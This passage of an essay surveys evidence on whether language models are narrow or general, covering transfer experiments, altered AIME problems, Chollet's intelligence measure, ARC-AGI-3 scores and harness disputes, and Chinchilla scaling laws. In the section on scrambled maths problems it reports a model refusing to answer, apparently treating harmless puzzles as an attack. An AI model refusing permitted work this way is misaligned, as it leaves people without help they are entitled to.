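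The gap is strong evidence that current training is inefficient but weak evidence that the trained model is narrow, because pretraining happens only once and the model can then take up equiantonyms from a single sentence. Inefficient training matters more where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or a machine that only one factory uses. The philosopher Raphaël Millière told Scienceline about an image generator that could draw a pelican riding a bicycle but, when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old drew the reversed scene at once. This is one anecdote about one unnamed system, but it illustrates how a model can default to a common arrangement when asked for a rare one.

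If developers can obtain enough data for the tasks that matter, they can work around this obstacle with known methods, which makes it an engineering problem. Removing it by matching a child's efficiency would probably take new methods. According to *Once Upon a Time*, the most promising results of earlier BabyLM contests came from changes to the models' design and training objective.

### Whether training in one subject helps in another

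A language model transfers learning between subjects if, for example, practice in mathematics improves its programming. Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, conclude that transfer is limited and that models tend towards "narrow, task-specific learning". They gave six models 1,000 bar exam questions and 240 reasoning puzzles, then checked whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other. But the models dated from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and differed in size, data and developer, so a correlation across the six cannot show how training in law affects reasoning.

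In a controlled experiment, Huan, Li and colleagues trained two versions of the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025). One version learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, while the other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each type. The "other reasoning" tests cover science, programming, planning and medicine, and the last group includes conversation and following instructions.

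| Tests | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores in all three groups. Imitation improved reasoning overall but lowered the programming score from 29.7% to 21.9% and more than halved the average on the last group. Training on the same subject can therefore broaden a model's abilities or damage them, depending on the method.

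The best reply is that something other than the mathematics may have helped. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on sets of 5,000 prompts from different sources. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, raised it to 82.3%. Chat training also raised the mathematics score from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% reached with mathematics training. Yin and colleagues interpret this as transfer in both directions. Another possibility is that the base model had learned programming and mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any sensible reward draws those abilities out. Most of the gains appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which favours this second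 explanation.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give a similar account of larger tasks. They have an interest in the result because they work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside tests. On one test, which involves building complete systems that take hours to build, it improved from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20, in a harness it had never used in training. On another test, most of the original model's failures were close to succeeding, and the typical failed attempt passed 86% of the required checks. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned to finish the job, for example by meeting every requirement and checking its results. All six tests involve computer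 work, so the transfer was between similar kinds of tasks. In earlier work, however, the same group trained a model on office tasks with no programming, and its score on a software test rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce occasionally. Yin and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They allowed up to 32 attempts at each competition problem, and the trained models still solved more problems than the original. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the original should have been catching up by then, although 32 attempts may be too few to tell. Either explanation counts against calling the model narrow, because a narrow system such as Deep Blue has no programming ability that practice at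 chess could bring out.

### What happens when familiar problems change

A model might still score highly because it has seen the questions before. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, tested this with problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. For each problem, a language model wrote a program that produced new versions with different numbers, names and wording but the same calculation. The average score of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 84.5% on the original 2024 problems to 70.3% on the new versions, and every model did worse. In one failure, a model reused a step from the original solution that didn't work with the new numbers.

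In control tests on equally hard problems that had not circulated widely, the average score fell only from 58.3% to 57.3% when the numbers were changed. It did not fall on GSM8K, a well-known set of easy school problems. On the 2025 AIME problems, which had been public for less time, scores fell by 7 points, half as much as on the 2024 problems. Familiarity therefore inflated some scores considerably, but the models still solved about 70% of competition problems with new numbers, which they could not have done by recalling the old answers.

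In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. They reversed words, wrote sentences in zigzags or mixed two problems together, and told the model how to undo the change. Averaged over 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for models with downloadable weights, some of which failed completely on text broken into separate letters. Accuracy fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly because it refused to answer. Its safety training may have led it to treat scrambled text as an attack. Sensitivity to format is therefore a weakness of some language models, but the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that it is not inherent to all of them.

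### The sense of "narrow" that still fits

Language models such as GPT-5 are better described as uneven than as narrow, a term that fits a chess engine. They take on tasks that nobody trained them for, and training in one subject can improve their work in others. But they are less reliable when a problem departs from a familiar pattern, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) finds that reasoning models still need extensive knowledge of a domain to adapt within it.

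Kriuk's sense still fits in part, depending on the change the model has to make. Suppose a company alters its refund policy. A model with access to the company's documents can find the new rule, apply it to a complaint and correct its own mistakes if a tool reports an error, without anyone having to redesign anything. But for the model to apply the rule in every future conversation, someone usually has to put it in the prompt, keep the documents up to date or retrain the model. A harness that lets the model keep its own notes removes some of this work.

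## Tests of learning in unfamiliar environments

A model that handles a company's new refund policy well may have read thousands of refund policies in training. The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A high test score is evidence of skill, but Chollet argued that developers can increase a system's skill without making it any better at learning.

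Developers can make a program skilled at a task by writing prior knowledge of the solution into it, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by giving it enough data. Chollet imagined a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough examples, it could play that game superbly but would be useless at any other. Chollet saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

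Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two people take up chess knowing equally little about it, and one reaches a certain standard after 100 games while the other needs 10,000. They now play equally well, but the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition.

### Chollet's measure

In symbols, with a lower-case p for probability, the intelligence of a system is

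$$I=\underset{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

T is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks we care about. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching θ. C is a course of training that gets the system to θ, and p is its probability. Training that fails adds nothing to the sum, so a system scores lower if it learns a task only half the time.

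Chollet measures the three terms in the fraction relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task, the same notion of complexity that Legg and Hutter used. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system contains before training. E, for experience, adds up the new and relevant information the system receives during training. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write, given the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. GD is zero if the final test only repeats the training situations.

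For example, a system with P = 0.2, E = 0.3 and GD = 0.4 scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. If developers train another system on so many similar tasks that P = 0.9, only a tenth of the solution is missing at the start. GD can then be at most 0.1, so the score cannot exceed 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Prior knowledge lowers the score both by increasing the denominator and by leaving less to generalise.

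Nobody can calculate this exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score. Unlike them, Chollet limits the scope to tasks that people can learn, because human intelligence is itself specialised. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route between points on a map, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet had offered the definition as a practical guide for building tests, without claiming that it covered everything.

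### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Such a test has to limit how much prior knowledge can help. Chollet's puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which infants seem to have. It consists of the basics of number and geometry, and the understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

ARC-AGI-1, released with the 2019 paper, gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and keeps some puzzles private so that developers cannot train on them.

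ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. In a game called s5i5, it sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to experiment to learn what each control does. Clicking on one cell shortens a coloured mechanism, clicking on another lengthens a different one, and a third control performs a rotation. The model must then work out which arrangement would complete the level and plan the moves. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the model had to learn in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of Astra's notes from level 8, which list the length of each mechanism and a plan to extend the mechanism of colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to length 2, and then shorten colour 8 to length 1.

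The score for a level compares the number of moves that the AI made, a, with the number that a fairly efficient first-time human player needed, h:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize squares the ratio of the person's moves to the AI's, so an AI that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring penalises a system that finds the answer by trying everything. ARC Prize also limits the bonus for beating the person and gives later levels more weight. Because of the cost, it stops a model after five times the number of moves a person typically takes.

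ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

### How fast the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet took this as evidence that larger models were not getting better at unfamiliar problems. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important" jump and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had (quoted in Willison, 2024).

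Scores dropped on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, o3 scored 3%, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

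Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose, and faster. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. That month, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra did so at the start of September, at least in one of the two setups ARC Prize used. In that setup, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

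Astra is less cost-efficient. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The harness dispute

At first, ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with no tools. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* justifies this rule by arguing that an AGI would not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task. An experiment by researchers at Duke University supported the rule. They used a few of the public games to develop a harness, and its strategies helped in only some games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it.

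In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the minimal harness also deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

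ARC Prize responded by testing Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The alternative, the "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores may not be comparable with the 62.7% figure, because the leaderboard gives only one score per model, and the one for GPT-6 Astra is its score with the Provider Adapter.

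Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these results came from different setups, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

### Whether keeping the reasoning is outside help

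Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning is in a position closer to theirs. The two settings also contain no information about the games, unlike the Duke harness, which people designed with particular games in mind.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions and lets testers read the notes that a model carries forward, whereas the retained reasoning is hidden from them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. But this makes the test partly one of note-taking. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only written notes would probably do worse too. Keeping the reasoning is a fair condition for testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game.

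A third setup, the PRO-LONG harness, gives the model more help by letting it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no notepad or computer to program, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is good evidence that some apparent limits of models are engineering problems. Both runs used the same weights, and the better run used existing methods and cost about $7,000 less. Much of the gain may have come from better handling of the game's history rather than from preserving the model's private reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little private reasoning to keep, yet Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and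 96.7% with the adapter.

The model itself also accounts for part of the advance. With much the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and five weeks later Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones, a difference that must come mostly from the model. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and without that knowledge they cannot tell whether the improvement came from more of the same training or a new method.

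Some developers report even larger gains from a harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.2% to 99.95%, and TNW reports that the same model completed every level with Nvidia's harness. Such results are much stronger evidence of general ability if the harness's builders had never seen the games. ARC Prize, for example, has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

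Work on harnesses is also important. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps began as a harness technique that outside researchers used with GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into o1, which was the breakthrough in reasoning models.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It described Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Much of life is less clearly defined. A new manager, for example, has to decide what the goal should be and may not find out for months whether the choice was right. Marcus also called success on the test impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

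Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's statement before it appeared, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated a much harsher remark by Chollet, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said this on a podcast in 2024, before o3, so he was not judging Astra.

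Another reason for caution is that Chollet's formula includes P, the knowledge a system had beforehand, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. The test counts moves, which measure only the experience a system needs within a game. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should not be used for AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and language models are trained on more text than any person could read. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much that text can help. But if Astra had been trained on thousands of similar games, it could finish in fewer moves than people and still score poorly on the formula.

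### The charge of moving goalposts

Critics can point to a pattern in which ARC Prize presents a test as a measure of the gap between AI and AGI, a model passes it, and ARC Prize announces a harder one. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* introduced its data on human players with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A few months later, Astra outperformed most of those players, but ARC Prize still said evidence of AGI was lacking.

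The two statements are consistent if learning new games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Failing a task that ordinary people can do is strong evidence that a system lacks the full range of human abilities, while passing shows that it has one of the many abilities it needs. ARC Prize also said at the launch that mastering the test would not prove AGI. Still, passing must be some evidence of AGI if failing was evidence against it.

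Chollet's reply to the charge is that developers can pass a test by training for its type. A company can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, and expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3 at greater expense. Some evidence suggests that at least one model had been trained on ARC data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code used in ARC puzzles.

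That shows familiarity with the format, but not how much it raised the score. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, and its post on Astra reports no comparable sign of special training. A contributor to the forum thread had predicted that models would do well on ARC-AGI-3 and that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it. ARC Prize instead called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do.

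Scores fell to almost nothing with each new version of the test, partly because every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. Chollet's side could also argue that such falls should not happen to a system that learns as people do, but a test designer can find weaknesses in any system with uneven abilities. The low starting scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also partly due to a harness that discarded the models' reasoning.

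A fairer test of the two explanations would give Astra a new format that no developer had been able to train for and that was not chosen because current models fail at it. If Astra learned the format about as quickly as a person does, the argument that it had only practised this type of test would be weak. If it needed another round of training first, the developers would still be doing part of the adapting. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These may be valuable, but most people could not pass a demanding version of either, so failing one would not show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

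## What scaling delivers, and why some researchers think it is not enough

When GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, Marcus complained that outsiders could not tell whether it had received more of the same training or a new method. AI researchers call more of the same "scaling", which originally meant increasing model size, training data and computing power. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the remaining work is mostly engineering. Many researchers doubt that it is enough, including a large majority of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that even people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

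### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

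L is the loss, the average penalty per token for poor predictions. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know whether a letter will begin "Dear Anna" or "Dear Tom". The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

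Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives a best ratio of tokens to weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 analysis, derives how the ratio depends on the computing budget C:

$$\frac{D}{N}\propto C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

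If α and β are about equal, the exponent is near zero and the ratio hardly changes, so developers should increase model size and data in the same proportion. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per weight. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending a tenfold increase in computing power on a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used as much computation as it had for Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many weights but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

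### What a hundred times the computing power buys

For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives

$$L\approx1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.0835+0.1632\approx1.937$$

A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much data needs a hundred times the computing power. The tenfold increase divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9:

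$$L\approx1.69+0.0382+0.0856\approx1.814$$

The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 6% and raises the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the true next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. A second hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only half as much, about 0.06, and no amount of computing power would bring it below 1.69. The first increase still removes half of all the loss that scaling could remove.

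These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
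|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest possible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size and data | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss with ten times as much of both | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Reduction | 6% | 4% |

The correction strengthened the main finding. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to a different collection of web text and arrived at almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions for Gopher's computing budget. However, the stated margin of error was too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that achieving it would have required about 600,000 training runs, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that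 it was more than forty times too narrow.

The formula also describes past results better than it predicts the results of much larger models, which is a bigger problem for forecasters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the size gap grows between the small models used for fitting and the large model being predicted. The example above extrapolates to 700 billion weights from models of 16 billion or fewer, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

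Developers also have reason to ignore the 20-to-1 rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on about 36 tokens for every weight, or 364 for every weight active at one time.

### Loss, abilities and AGI

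People who say that scaling works may mean that loss keeps falling, that falling loss brings useful abilities, or that those abilities will add up to AGI. The formula supports only the claim about loss.

That claim has held up well beyond Chinchilla. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. We cannot compare these figures with Chinchilla's, because they were measured on different material. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same code and reported 0.819, so the progress is not confined to one company. But the progress was uneven, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and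 GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped sharply in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may explain part of this pattern.

Lower loss has usually come with better performance. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss was only 1% to 3% lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the exam questions. A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in performance partly because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. If one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 90% gains a valuable ability, but its average loss falls by only 0.002.

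OpenAI links particular levels of loss to particular abilities, such as fluent conversation at 0.99 and major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, but acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which level. Lower loss is therefore a reasonable sign that a model will improve, but it doesn't reliably predict which abilities it will gain. Mowshowitz doubts that the jump in mathematics can be credited to lower loss, since developers were improving everything else at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing perfectly would also predict the mistakes people make.

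No formula connects useful abilities to AGI. Scaling could produce AGI only if every ability in the chosen definition improves with scale, and some may not. On the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 but still got zero for storing new memories. A rising average is weak evidence that scaling will improve an ability that has not begun to improve. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also argues that predicting text will not give a system an adequate model of the physical world.

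### Whether developers will run out of data

The Chinchilla rule makes data a serious constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion weights would need 216 trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If model size and data grow at the same rate, each has to double every year to match that growth. Starting from the 20 trillion tokens used for Nemotron, a developer would need 640 trillion after five years, but the amount people write does not double each year.

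Better data can partly replace more data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that the best number of tokens per weight was lower for higher-quality text. Developers can also produce training data by having models attempt tasks and keeping the attempts that worked, as Chollet said they could do with ARC puzzles. Genewein and colleagues think such data, from simulations and the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly.

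Training on model-generated data works best where a computer can check the answer. No quick test can establish whether a model has run a hospital ward well, and a model that trains on its own unchecked output may reinforce its own errors. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress yet, though the company does not disclose how much of its training data came from other models. The data limit looks like an engineering problem for mathematics and programming, but nobody has yet demonstrated an equally good source of data for work that takes months to judge.

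### Diminishing returns and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula itself implies diminishing returns. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single model faces a further penalty because it has to serve too many tasks. The best weights for translating poetry are probably not the best for proving theorems, so a model that does both has to compromise. The paper also argues that a single model needs far more examples. In its analysis, the error on a problem with k dimensions falls in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of examples. Halving the error takes about a million times as many examples if k is 20, but only 32 times as many if k is 5. The paper therefore proposes dividing the work among specialised agents, each facing a simpler problem, with a router that sends each task to the right agent.

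The comparison favors the agents because it assumes that the single model exploits none of the structure in its data and that the router makes almost no mistakes. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model's other skills instead of forcing a compromise between them, although training the model to imitate solutions damaged some of them. Even if Liao and colleagues are right about single models, building a team of agents from existing models could still be an engineering problem.

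The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, provides more direct evidence of whether progress is slowing. It combines scores from many tests into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. The scale has no natural zero, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Index |
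|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162 |

The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by about 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared. Progress therefore accelerated in the years when many critics expected it to stall. A separate measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI.

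But gains can stay steady despite diminishing returns if the inputs grow fast enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of computing. Together, these multiply effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. By those estimates, each 14-point gain has taken about ten times as much effective computing power as the one before.

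Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year forever. If it levelled off, the other two factors would still multiply effective computing power by 4.5 a year. If the index rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in that power, progress would slow by about 40%. The slowdown would be nearer 30% if software improves as fast as Epoch AI estimates, with the same ability needing a sixth as much computing power each year. The slowdown could be larger than either figure, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to expect progress to slow when budgets stop growing, but not to expect it to stop.

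### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others. In one early example, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111, it answered 1110. A person would have inferred the rule "copy the input". The part of the network responsible for the last digit had never been trained to produce a 1, and a million more even numbers would not have changed that. If large language models have the same weakness, scaling lets them cover more cases without learning the underlying rules.

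Some recent evidence fits this view. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that models scored lower on altered versions of well-known competition problems. But the models still solved most of the altered problems, and AI systems have since solved research problems whose answers could not have been in any training set. Genewein and colleagues list several such results, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in a finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

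Marcus could answer that mathematics suits these models unusually well, because they can practise on a great many worked examples and a computer can check each step. He could also point out that many of the best results come from models that write and run programs. Programs consist of explicit rules, which Marcus has long recommended combining with neural networks.

The harder problem for his argument is deciding what counts as unfamiliar to a model that has trained on a large share of all public text. If critics decide only after a model fails, no result could count against them. The strong claim that neural networks cannot go beyond their training examples is difficult to reconcile with new proofs. But there is good support for the milder claim that models become less reliable as tasks become less familiar. This matters for AGI because ordinary jobs keep producing situations that nobody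 anticipated.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling attracted particular attention because, as a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, he had done as much as anyone to establish it. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by spending more on pretraining. But he said data was running short, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He concluded that the field was returning to research, with much bigger computers than before.

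Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. Models score very well on difficult tests, yet one asked to fix a bug may introduce a second bug and, when told about it, bring back the first. By then Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which was relying on new research, so he had a commercial interest in this view as well as expertise.

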